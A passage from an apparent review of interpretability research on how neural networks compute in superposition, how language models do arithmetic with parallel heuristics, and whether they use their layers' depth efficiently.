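The last row is the AND. If a weight is positive with probability $p$, the shares are $p^2$ for class A, $p(1-p)$ for each of B1 and B2, and $(1-p)^2$ for class C. Newgas's text gives $p(1-p)$ for class C as well, but this is a misprint, since the four shares must add to 1.

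The result depends on the ReLU. Without it, the last row would be zero everywhere, because A + C and B1 + B2 contain the same four weights and would always be equal. A different readout from the same neurons gives a different function. For example, $\tfrac{20}{3}(\text{B1} + \text{B2} - 2\text{C})$ is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is active, which is XOR. The layer therefore produces varied responses from which the readout can assemble any function of two inputs, not just AND.

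Other active inputs disturb these values but do little harm. Suppose $a$ is active and $b$ is not. Classes A and B1 have the same weight on $a$, so other inputs affect them equally on average, and their average difference is still zero. The same is true of B2 and C. The remaining error is random noise, which shrinks as the readout averages over more neurons. With the weights above, 1,000 neurons and two other active inputs, a reading that should be 0 is typically off by about 0.06. In a sparse hand-built layer of the same size, with 25 neurons for each pair, that reading would be too high by about 0.32 on average.

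Newgas estimates that the dense circuit's squared error grows as $s^2/d$, where $s$ is the number of active inputs and $d$ is the number of neurons. The estimate for the sparse construction is $s/\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithms. By these estimates, the dense circuit is more accurate when $s$ is well below $\sqrt{d}$. Both estimates rely on several approximations that Newgas does not prove.

Weight decay also favours spreading computations out. Newgas trained with this common penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Ten weights of 0.1 add up to the same total as a single weight of 1, but the sum of their squares is only a tenth as large.

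This circuit does not seem to require scarce neurons. When Newgas gave the layer as many neurons as pairs, a separate neuron could have computed each AND exactly, but training still spread each AND over the whole layer.

The circuit disappeared when too many inputs were active at once. When about ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, training often found one of two cruder solutions, mainly in layers with no more neurons than inputs. One was roughly $0.4(a+b)$, which gives 0.8 when both inputs are active and 0.4 when only one is. In the other, the first layer kept its random starting weights and only the readout learned.

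Leaving the first layer random does limited harm. When Newgas deliberately froze random first-layer weights, the trained readout followed a similar pattern. Two-valued weights improved the error by only a constant factor. This agrees with the proof by Hänni and colleagues that a sufficiently wide random layer makes every pairwise AND readable. Although neurons were scarce, the readout had about five million weights for the 4,950 pairs, so the experiment doesn't test the limit that Adler and Shavit derived by counting parameters. Newgas also used only one hidden layer and did not test whether a second would have changed the circuit.

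### A hundred functions from fifty neurons

A dispute over another small network shows how easily an experiment can appear to demonstrate computation in superposition. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to test a method for splitting a model's weights into components. It had 50 neurons and 100 inputs. Each input was active 1% of the time, with a value between −1 and 1. For each input $x_i$, the network had to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$.

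With one neuron per function, such a network can compute 50 of the 100 ReLUs perfectly but none of the other 50. The trained network had a lower error than this solution. It computed all 100 functions about equally well, but none very accurately. When an input was 1, the output was about 1.6 instead of 2. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" rather than "computation in superposition" because they suspected that it depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

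The problem came from the residual stream. A fixed random matrix turned the 100 inputs into directions in a 1,000-dimensional stream, and its transpose read them out at the end. The stream could therefore carry $x_i$ to the output without the neurons, which only had to add $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. But the 100 random directions were not quite at right angles. Their dot products were typically about 0.03, so each output also received about 3% of every other active input, with a random sign.

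Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that this changes the task. The neurons can lower the total error by cancelling the stray contributions, so what they really have to produce is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ contains the stray contributions with their signs reversed. The second term is a linear mixture of the inputs, and nobody had meant it to be part of the task.

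If the network really computed 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons, it should still do well without the mixture. Ignoring a function gives a mean squared error of 1/6, the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. A network that ignores half of the functions and computes the rest exactly has an average error of 1/12 per function, or about 0.0833. Bhagat and colleagues found that networks trained with $M = 0$ did not beat this baseline on sparse inputs. Networks trained with the mixture did, but lost their advantage as soon as training continued without it. The advantage also grew with the size of the entries in $M$, up to a standard deviation of about 0.03.

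These results may arise because the outputs of 50 neurons can vary in only 50 directions. Without mixing, the target is equally large in all 100 directions, so a network that covers only 50 misses half of the target. Mixing makes the target larger in some directions and smaller in others, so a network that covers the 50 largest misses less. The trained neurons did lie mostly in the 50 directions where $M$ contributes most.

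This probably isn't the whole mechanism. Bhagat and colleagues built a network by hand from $M$ alone, and its error was below 0.0833 for a range of mixing strengths but higher than the trained network's. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs without error bars. Still, the result with $M = 0$ shows that the original network's low error was not good evidence of computation in superposition. Braun and colleagues had split the 50 neurons between two layers and found similar behaviour, but that version had the same random matrix and so the same unintended mixture.

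### Changing the penalty for errors

Without the mixture, the number of functions the network learns depends on how training penalises errors. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection and trained 50 neurons to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 inputs. Under the usual squared error, the network computed half of the functions and did not learn the rest. When they penalised the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 about equally well.

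The fourth power matters because sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones. Suppose a network can make one error of 1 or an error of 0.1 on each of 100 outputs. With squared error, the total loss is 1 in both cases. With the fourth power, the total loss is still 1 for the single large error but only 0.01 for the 100 small ones.

Every power above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect. They measured how unevenly the error was spread by dividing its standard deviation across the 100 functions by its mean. This ratio was 0.999 under squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 under the higher powers. The ratio barely changed between training runs.

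They also worked out most of what the network does. Each input has large positive weights (about 0.34) to between five and seven of the 50 neurons, and slightly negative weights to the rest. Each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. The set of neurons an input activates works as its code, and the output layer approximately inverts this encoding to recover the input's value.

A swapping test supports this account. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations from one input and placed them on the neurons in another input's code. For every pair of inputs with codes of equal length, the largest output was then the one for the second input. The network therefore identifies an input by which neurons are active, not by their exact activations.

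Once the codes are known, three numbers describe the network fairly well: one weight for neurons in an input's code, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. A network built from these numbers has 1.13 times the trained network's loss, whereas one that computes half of the functions and ignores the rest has about 28 times the loss. The particular codes hardly matter, since the network did just as well with codes that the researchers generated to have five neurons per input, equal use of every neuron and little overlap.

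Because inputs share neurons in this network, an active input's neurons also send small signals to the outputs of other inputs. The network reduces these signals by scaling everything down, so its outputs are only about 81% of the correct values.

This is much better evidence than the original network provided, and the code resembles the random groups in the sparse Universal-AND construction. It is unclear how often ordinary training would produce this code, since training with squared error did not. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers in the dispute, so the correction came from within the same line of research, and independent groups have not yet replicated much of it.

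A separate experiment suggests that training can find shared codes without an unusual loss. In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a small network to take a set of tokens and assign equal probability to each of them and almost none to any other token. The loss was the divergence between the correct probabilities and the network's, similar to the loss used to train language models to predict text. There were far more tokens than dimensions.

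The network learned a random-looking code for each token. Its hidden layer mostly records whether any active token uses a given position, not how many do. A token then gets the highest score if every position in its code is on. This method is called a Bloom filter, a compact way of testing whether an item belongs to a set.

This network's errors differ from those of the networks above. It is almost exactly right on most inputs, but occasionally the codes of several active tokens together cover the whole code of an absent one, and the network treats the absent token as present. Rare large errors are acceptable in a task that only has to be right most of the time. Gibson explains the mechanism only in part and doesn't claim that large models use it.

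None of these results are evidence about the effect of depth. A single ReLU computes each function in the compressed-computation task exactly, so another layer would help only by adding neurons. Gibson's network also had one hidden layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether shared codes would still appear in networks with several layers, and whether such networks would also learn to correct errors.

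### Reading shared codes from the signs of weights

Adler and colleagues asked whether training finds codes like the one Adler and Shavit constructed, which gives each output its own set of neurons. They trained a network with 16 inputs, one layer of 16 neurons and a single output. The output had to be true if at least one of eight ANDs was true, and each input belonged to exactly one AND.

The table of first-layer weights looks random until the two inputs of each AND are placed next to each other and only the neurons with a positive weight to the output are kept. The two columns for each AND then have nearly the same pattern of positive and negative signs. The neurons where both inputs have positive weights form a *feature channel* for that AND. In one network, the channel for "$x_3$ and $x_{11}$" had six neurons and the channel for "$x_5$ and $x_{12}$" had five, and three neurons belonged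 to both.

The neurons with negative output weights help prevent false positives. Suppose $x_3$ and $x_4$, which belong to different ANDs, are both active. Their channels share two neurons, which wrongly push the output towards "true". Both inputs also activate another neuron, whose negative output weight cancels that push. When $x_3$ and $x_{11}$ are active instead, this neuron receives a positive signal from one and a negative signal from the other, so it has little effect.

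Adler and colleagues could usually reconstruct the whole formula from the first-layer weights alone. They ignored the signs of the weights and matched each input with the other input whose weights were most similar. This worked almost perfectly once the network had enough training data to learn the formula well.

As in Newgas's experiment, the network didn't need to share neurons, because it had two for every AND. Another network, which detected four consecutive 1s in a string of 128 bits, also shared neurons without needing to. It had 128 neurons for the 125 places where such a run can start, but it used about 13 for each place, with overlaps. Adler and colleagues suggest that training settles on shared codes because there are many more of them than solutions with separate neurons. They don't prove this, but the examples show that shared neurons alone are not evidence that a network has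 too few neurons, let alone too few layers.

They also made neurons scarce by lengthening the formula while keeping the network the same size. These networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and the formulas had up to 64 ANDs of four inputs each. Errors began when the formula had about as many ANDs as the network had neurons.

A count of the positive weights explains why. About half of the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of the input weights to those neurons are positive. If nearly all of the input weights were positive, a neuron could not distinguish four inputs from the same AND from four inputs from different ANDs. A network with 32 neurons and 32 inputs therefore has about $16 \times 16 = 256$ positive weights available for channels. Each AND needs four of them at every neuron in its channel, so there are enough for 64 pairings of an AND with a neuron, or an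 average of two neurons for each of 32 ANDs. Errors started when the average fell below roughly 1.5 to 2 neurons per AND, and the networks did not seem to have another method of computing the ANDs.

This is far below what theory allows for ANDs of two inputs, where a layer of $n$ neurons might compute up to about $n^2/\log n$. The comparison isn't quite fair, because ANDs of four inputs use more of a layer's capacity, and Adler and colleagues report that networks could handle many more ANDs of two. Training did find overlapping codes, but they added little capacity. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these networks did not really achieve superposition, since errors appeared as soon as the features began to outnumber the neurons.

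The depth was again fixed, at one hidden layer and an output neuron. Each hidden neuron combines all four inputs of an AND in one step, but neurons would also do so in a network with a separate one for each AND.

### Interference weights in a small language model

The networks discussed so far performed artificial tasks with known features. Turner and colleagues looked for the side effects of sharing in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary English text and code. It had 1,024 neurons and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They were mainly concerned with the stream, where dimensions rather than neurons are scarce and the directions that represent features overlap.

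The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Part of its prediction comes from the direct effect of the current token on the score of each possible next token. This gives about 16.8 million effects, one for each pair of current and next tokens. The model calculates each effect as the dot product of two vectors with 256 coordinates, rather than storing it separately. All these vectors together contain only about 2.1 million numbers, so the model can't set every effect independently, and some are by-products of others.

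For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest direct effect of "IN" is to raise the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this effect changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. Turner and colleagues call such a useless or harmful connection through the narrow stream an *interference weight*.

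The model gets the word right because its components make different errors. The direct path as a whole gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". Only "E" scores fairly well on all three, so it has the highest total. This resembles the AND circuits above, where averaging over many neurons removes their individual errors.

Turner and colleagues then extended the analysis to the whole model. They replaced the MLP's neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates the MLP with more interpretable features. Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into 331 million weights. They estimated how much each weight changed the predictions. For a random sample of weights, they also measured whether removing each one made the predictions better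 or worse.

Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the predictions raised the loss by only about 0.01, from about 3.4, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The weights with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful. In the sample, the total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. Training can evidently leave a great deal of interference in a network as long as that interference rarely changes the output.

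The size of a weight was a poor indicator of its importance. For instance, one feature activates on line breaks, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. These weights have very little effect because signals arriving through attention cancel them almost exactly.

The model was still complex after interference was removed. Nearly half of the sampled weights were helpful on average. Counting only those with a statistically clear benefit would still leave tens of millions to explain in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the same computation would look sparser if described in terms of, say, languages or parts of speech. If they are right, some of the apparent entanglement comes from the choice of features rather than the network.

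They blame the narrow stream because nothing in training would have favoured a large effect of "IN" on "utions" if that effect could have been set directly. This argument is convincing for a single example, but they studied only one width and one depth. With one layer, the stray effects go straight into the final scores, where other paths can outweigh them. In a deeper model, later layers would also use them as input, and these results don't show how much interference such a model could tolerate.

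## Rules of thumb working in parallel inside transformers

The one-layer model found the right token by adding up paths that were each wrong on their own. Much larger language models do arithmetic in a similar way, applying many rough rules in parallel and giving the answer that fits them best. A person who adds 36 and 59 on paper works in sequence, because the second column needs the carry from the first. They add 6 and 9, write 5, carry 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1.

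### Heuristic neurons

The most detailed evidence comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, in which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four open models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They mainly examined Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers and encodes any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. They used activation patching to find which components affect the answer. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced a single component's activation with the one from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed.

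Only a few attention heads had much effect. They copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues fixed every component outside this circuit at its average activation, the model kept 96% of its performance, on a measure based on the score of the correct answer.

Patching single neurons narrowed this down further. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. Most of these are *heuristic neurons*, which each detect a simple pattern in the numbers. Many directly raise the scores of the answers that fit their pattern. One neuron in layer 24, for example, is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists the main types. Some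 respond to a range of values, a remainder after division, a pattern of digits or two equal operands. Others promote a small set of answers to divisions.

A few such rules can single out 158, the answer to 226 − 68. The range from 150 to 180 contains 31 numbers, but if another neuron favours numbers that end in 8 and a third favours results between 140 and 165, only 158 gets support from all three. No rule needs the result of another, so one layer could apply them all.

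In practice, some of the rules depend on each other in short chains, because neurons that respond to only one operand often write features that later neurons use.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. A neuron counted as a match if the prompts that most activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts the rule covers, so the match could be fairly loose. The 91% is a share of neurons, and the 96% describes the whole circuit, whatever its neurons do, so neither figure measures how much of the model's arithmetic the rules explain.

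Switching neurons off is a more direct test. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. For each prompt, they also removed neurons belonging to the rules that should apply to its numbers. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. The rules therefore contribute to the answers, and each answer depends on several of them.

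In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, so the model's mistakes don't come from a lack of rules. But those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Some fail to respond to numbers they should cover, and others respond but add little to the correct answer's score.

Nikankin and colleagues chose the types by looking at activation patterns, so they may have imposed human categories on the network. They also note that models that read each digit as a separate token might work differently. The school method needs separate digits, which Llama3-8B doesn't receive.

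### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's researchers reported a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. They imitated the model's MLPs with a transcoder, as in the one-layer study, and traced how its features affected one another on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". One path estimates the size of the sum, and another finds its last digit.

| Stage | Size of the sum | Last digit |
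|---|---|---|
| Properties of the inputs | near 36, near 60 | ends in 6, ends in 9 |
| Combination looked up | near 36 plus near 60 | 6 plus 9 |
| Property of the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and 95 is the closest to 92. The size path can therefore be wrong by almost five in either direction without changing the answer. The method has no separate step for carrying the 1, because the size estimate already includes it. The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision, which helps with the estimate.

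To check the graph, the researchers reversed the activation of one group of features at a time. Reversing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. The model answered 98, as it would if it kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself to get the last digit. But reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, where the same reasoning would give 92, so the exact numbers may be partly luck. Disturbing the size features, in turn, did not affect the last-digit path.

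The lookup stage exists for a reason that concerns depth. Suppose a neuron applies a ReLU to a weighted sum, and the two operands contribute to that sum separately. Could it detect "the sum is 5" in one step? It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Write $f(a,b)$ for its input before the ReLU. Then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4),$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right is positive too, and the neuron responds to a wrong sum. The network therefore needs an intermediate layer between the operands and an exact property of their sum.

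This minimum depends on the type of neuron, so a small change in a layer's design can remove a step that another network needs. In Llama 3.1, each neuron applies a smooth variant of ReLU to one weighted sum and multiplies the result by another. With an ordinary ReLU instead, such a neuron could compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-4)\times(6-a-b)$. If $a+b$ is a whole number, this product is positive only when $a+b=5$.

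A lookup feature can compute something narrow and still be useful in many contexts, including text with no written sum. According to a companion article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the "6 plus 9" feature is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model has to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

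When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain addition from human explanations in its training data and learned to do addition separately.

The trace is incomplete because the largest transcoder for Haiku reproduced the MLPs' outputs with an average error of about 22%, and the method doesn't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. The interventions make it unlikely that the two paths are artefacts, but the transcoder may have missed others.

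### Addition on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the same skill in terms of circles. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number by its position on a straight line and on several circles, each of which repeats every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles on each circle.

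On the ten-dial, each step is 36 degrees. The number 36 is at position 6, or 216 degrees, and 59 is at position 9, or 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, so the sum ends in 5. On the hundred-dial, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

The hundred-dial would be enough on its own if the network could read it exactly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of 10 degrees could turn 95 into 92 or 98. On the ten-dial, the same error is less than a third of the gap between digits. Using the hundred-dial for approximate size and the ten-dial for the last digit is much like the two-path method in Haiku.

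In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, on addition and found that it adds using waves of different frequencies. Slow waves roughly locate the answer, and fast waves determine whether it is even and its remainder when divided by 5 or 10. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's provisional answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

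In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the dials to 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. These neurons fall into separate clusters for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, whereas switching off all the other neurons in that MLP instead left it at 86%. Two of the 28 deal only with whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model more often gave a neighbouring number.

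The same neurons help compute which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by moving the internal result of the month question into an ordinary addition prompt, where the model tended to answer 14.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) extends the idea from addition to comparison. It defines its heuristics from the structure of the task and tests how well they predict a model's behaviour, whereas Nikankin and colleagues start from neurons. The two kinds of evidence can differ, because a model could behave as if it followed one simple rule while hundreds of neurons with different patterns produced that behaviour.

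### Whether the accounts of addition conflict

These accounts mostly describe the same neurons in different terms. For example, some neurons respond whenever the sum leaves a certain remainder when divided by 10. Nikankin and colleagues describe such a neuron as a remainder rule, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe it as part of the ten-dial. The article in the Transformer Circuits Thread likewise describes Haiku's features as coarser and finer versions of the dial method.

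Nikankin and colleagues consider the waves only part of the mechanism. Some features do fall outside them, such as Haiku's features for numbers that *start* with 9 or 95, which no small set of regular waves can describe. Kantamneni and Tegmark also acknowledge that the dials may be one method among several, and they could not isolate how the neurons turn two angles into their sum.

The findings also differ on which layers produce the waves. In GPT-2-XL, attention layers contributed most of the fast waves, while in Llama 3.1 a single MLP computes both fast and slow ones. The models themselves may differ, since Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-2-XL.

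The bigger difference is whether to call the result an algorithm. Feucht and colleagues found that the neurons in a cluster work together and that the sum of their outputs points to the right place on the dial, which is more orderly than a set of unrelated rules. But Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same research, calls the causal story incomplete, because the researchers had to make the dials' signals many times stronger than normal to control the answer. It seems fair to call what these 28 neurons do an algorithm and the wider set that supports them a bag of heuristics.

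Parallel rules also need not be entangled. The clusters in layer 18 share no neurons, and their output directions are at right angles. Addition, months, weekdays and hours all depend on these same clusters. Nikankin and colleagues found more overlap, with over half of the neurons important for each operation also important for another.

### Legal moves in Othello

The board game Othello is a better test than two-digit addition of what a network does when it has too few layers, because the addition takes only a couple of steps on paper. An Othello game lasts up to 60 moves, and each move can flip several of the opponent's pieces, so a person follows it by updating the board one move at a time. Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, receives only the list of moves and predicts which moves are legal next. Earlier research had shown that one can read the state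 of each square from the model's activations, and that changing this internal board changes the predicted moves.

Nikankin and colleagues mention a 2024 analysis that found many heuristics in this network. The analysts' best guess was that the model computes the board from many local rules, though they could not rule out that a compact algorithm exists as well. They traced one such rule in the first two layers. If a player moves to A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, the model shifts its estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule does not depend on who owns B4 and C4, so it sometimes fires when it shouldn't. Later layers then correct the error, and the model takes longer to reach the right board. Across many games, the estimates for individual squares moved up and down from layer to layer, as one would expect if imperfect rules conflicted.

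The evidence about legal moves is more systematic. The analysts looked for neurons that detect groups of the 1,036 arrangements of pieces that can make some move legal. They scored each neuron on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. In layers 4 to 6, neurons that scored above 0.99 and each promoted a single move covered 75% of the arrangements. With looser criteria, the share rose to 91%. Other neurons mainly track how many moves have been played, which is a useful hint because corners and edges tend to become legal late in the game.

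Removing one of these neurons usually had little effect. In layers 3 to 6, it lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. That fits a model with many overlapping rules, but it also makes the causal evidence for any one neuron modest. Only a few of the rules that reconstruct the board have been traced in detail.

A reader of the analysis doubted that an eight-layer network could have used a cleaner method. Suppose the model finishes computing the board state in layer 5. When it processes the next move, its first five layers can't use that board state, because a layer can read only what earlier layers have produced at earlier positions. A component that works out which pieces a move flips would need the finished board from the previous move, which depends on that component's own earlier output. Passing a finished board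 along would take at least one layer per move, so eight layers would cover about eight moves. The network therefore has to work from partly computed information about the past, and Othello-GPT seems to do this by making guesses that are probably right.

The reader had not thought hard about alternatives and did not claim to have a proof. Combining moves in pairs, as in the state-tracking shortcuts, would take only six rounds for 60 moves, but the network would need to represent what each stretch of moves does to every possible board. The reader also questioned whether a general rule would be simpler. The network would still have to apply the rule separately at every square in the same pass, which might be no simpler than learning separate rules for each square.

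### Is a bag of heuristics all there is?

Some people have extended these findings to neural networks in general. The strongest version of their view is that a network is only a bag of heuristics. On this view, each layer contains many simple functions learned from the data, later layers use the outputs of earlier ones, and what looks like reasoning is a large number of these functions chained together.

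The main objection to this claim is that it is hard to disprove. Every computer is built from simple logic gates, whether its program is a careful algorithm or a pile of special cases. The claim becomes testable only if the rules are limited, for example in how many other rules each may depend on. Its proponent accepts that it explains too much, and adds that interpretability researchers find simple rules more easily than complex structures, so simple rules are probably less common than the published evidence suggests.

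Critics also point to signs of more systematic reasoning. In one test, models decoded text in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They did well on shifts of 13, which are common online, as one would expect from memorised rules. But they also did better on small shifts than on large ones, as if they were moving one letter at a time and sometimes making a mistake. The proponent replied that a rule for moving one letter, applied repeatedly, is still a heuristic. By that definition, the two sides hardly disagree about the mechanism, and the remaining disagreement is about how long the chains of heuristics are.

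A 2026 version centred on depth describes a language model as a giant lookup table of shallow circuits, which share neurons and which the model combines as needed. The number of circuits would grow faster than the network's width, while the number of layers would limit the length of each circuit. Its author suggests that this explains why capable models so far don't seem to pursue goals relentlessly.

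One critic replied that this account greatly overestimates how much computation can share neurons, because the circuits have to fit into the weights. Adler and Shavit derived this limit by counting parameters. The same critic accepted that models contain many shallow circuits, but expected them to be shorter than a full pass and to trigger one another in sequence. A large enough system of such circuits could be very good at pursuing goals. The calculator in Llama 3.1 supports this picture of short, reusable parts, since one layer adds and later layers convert the result into a month.

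### Do the rules come from a lack of layers?

For addition, most of the evidence suggests that parallel rules are not a result of limited depth, even though they suit a network with few layers.

The parallel method hardly saves any steps on small numbers. On paper, 36 + 59 takes two steps, one for each column. Haiku also needs about two, one to look up the combinations and one to merge the results. The parallel method would save more steps on longer numbers, because each extra column adds a step on paper, but most of these experiments used two- or three-digit numbers.

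The models also have layers to spare. GPT-J has 28, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that it builds the sum in layers 14 to 18, then uses the later layers to turn it into an answer. Llama3-70B has 80 layers and Llama3-8B has 32, yet Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics in both. If a shortage of layers caused these heuristics, one would expect the deeper model to rely on them less. This comparison is only suggestive, because the larger model is also wider and neither model was trained to test this.

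Llama 3.1 takes more steps than necessary to add months. Small transformers can learn to add directly on a twelve-month circle, but Llama adds in ordinary numbers and then converts the result to a month. The extra step makes it less accurate. Feucht and colleagues found that, on month questions the model got wrong, its internal sum was still correct in 63% of their interventions. Goodfire suggests that having a limited number of parameters encourages the model to reuse one adder for several tasks. If so, the model uses extra depth to save parameters.

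Zhou and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. When they trained the same network on addition from random weights, it learned only the slow waves and was less accurate. Giving a randomly initialised model the pre-trained vectors for its number tokens restored perfect accuracy. The network's method therefore depended heavily on its initial representation of numbers, even though the number of layers stayed the same.

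Learning from examples could produce a collection of rules in a network of any depth, because training improves the network in small steps. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 improves some predictions as soon as it appears, whereas half of a procedure for carrying digits may improve none. Nikankin and colleagues found that heuristics accumulate gradually during training, which fits this explanation but would also fit if the network relied on heuristics because it had too few layers.

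Othello-GPT is a stronger candidate for an effect of depth, because eight layers are too few to update the board move by move. But the analysts thought the network was much too large for its task, with enough parameters to memorise many rules, and they suspected that a smaller one might have to learn a proper algorithm or store its features in superposition. A network with more than 60 layers could in principle compute the board after each move from the board before it. If such a network still learned local rules from the same games, the eight-layer limit would be a poor explanation for the rules in Othello-GPT.

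## Whether language models run short of depth

Othello-GPT may well run short of depth, but large language models have several times as many layers, and it is less clear that predicting text takes more sequential steps than they can perform. If a shortage of depth causes their entangled features, they should use most of their layers to build on earlier results, and they should use more layers for hard problems than for easy ones.

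### Skipping layers

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for both signs, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They first divided the length of the vector each layer adds to the residual stream by the length of the stream's own vector. On grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, this ratio held steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers.

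A small addition can still matter, so they also skipped layers one at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but affected the model's prediction about as much. The late layers therefore each seem to adjust the prediction without relying much on the others.

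Another version of the test skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect only at later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model then had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. So the late layers mostly don't compute partial results that the model reuses later in the text.

The conference version of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* adds the OLMo 2 models and draws the same conclusions. One exception is Qwen 3 32B, which uses all its layers. Its early layers seem to gather information separately, and it starts to combine information across tokens only around layer 40.

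Late layers contribute little partly because the residual stream grows as layers add to it, so an addition of the same length changes its direction less. Larger weights in the late layers could compensate, but weight decay discourages them. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) describes a proposed remedy that rescales each layer's normalised activations so that deeper layers learn something useful. The model's second half may therefore contribute little partly because of how the model is designed and trained, and not because it has nothing left to compute.

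### Harder questions and deeper models

A calculation step that needs the result of another step has to happen in a later layer. Csordás and colleagues therefore tested whether questions with more steps shift computation towards later layers. They used questions that link a known number of facts, and maths problems graded by difficulty, with 20 examples at each level. For each level they calculated a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by how much each layer affects later computation. The score did not rise with the number of facts or with difficulty.

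Csordás and colleagues also erased the information at one token, layer by layer, to find out how deep into the model it still affected the answer. In a calculation with several terms, all the terms mattered until about the middle of the model. If the model worked through the calculation in order, the later terms would matter until deeper layers than the earlier ones. This result fits the parallel heuristics found in arithmetic, although the team says it can't explain how models solve harder problems without deeper computation.

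One study compared models of different depths by training a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. Layers at the same relative position matched best, so a layer halfway through the small model best predicted one halfway through the large model. The larger model seems to spread similar computations over more layers instead of using the extra 20 for new ones. The study compared only one pair of models this way, and they also differ in width.

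Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the tests to Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5B to 32B. They defined "effective depth" as the point where a model stops building features and starts refining its prediction, and located it in three ways. One uses the direction of each layer's addition. An addition that points against the residual stream erases what is there, and one that points along it strengthens it. The other two use the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer to reveal its provisional prediction. For the 64-layer base model, the change came after these shares of the layers:

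| Sign of the change | Everyday language | Grade-school maths | Maths contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers switch from erasing to strengthening | 69% | 73% | 73% |
| Gap to the final prediction has halved | 95% | 91% | 94% |
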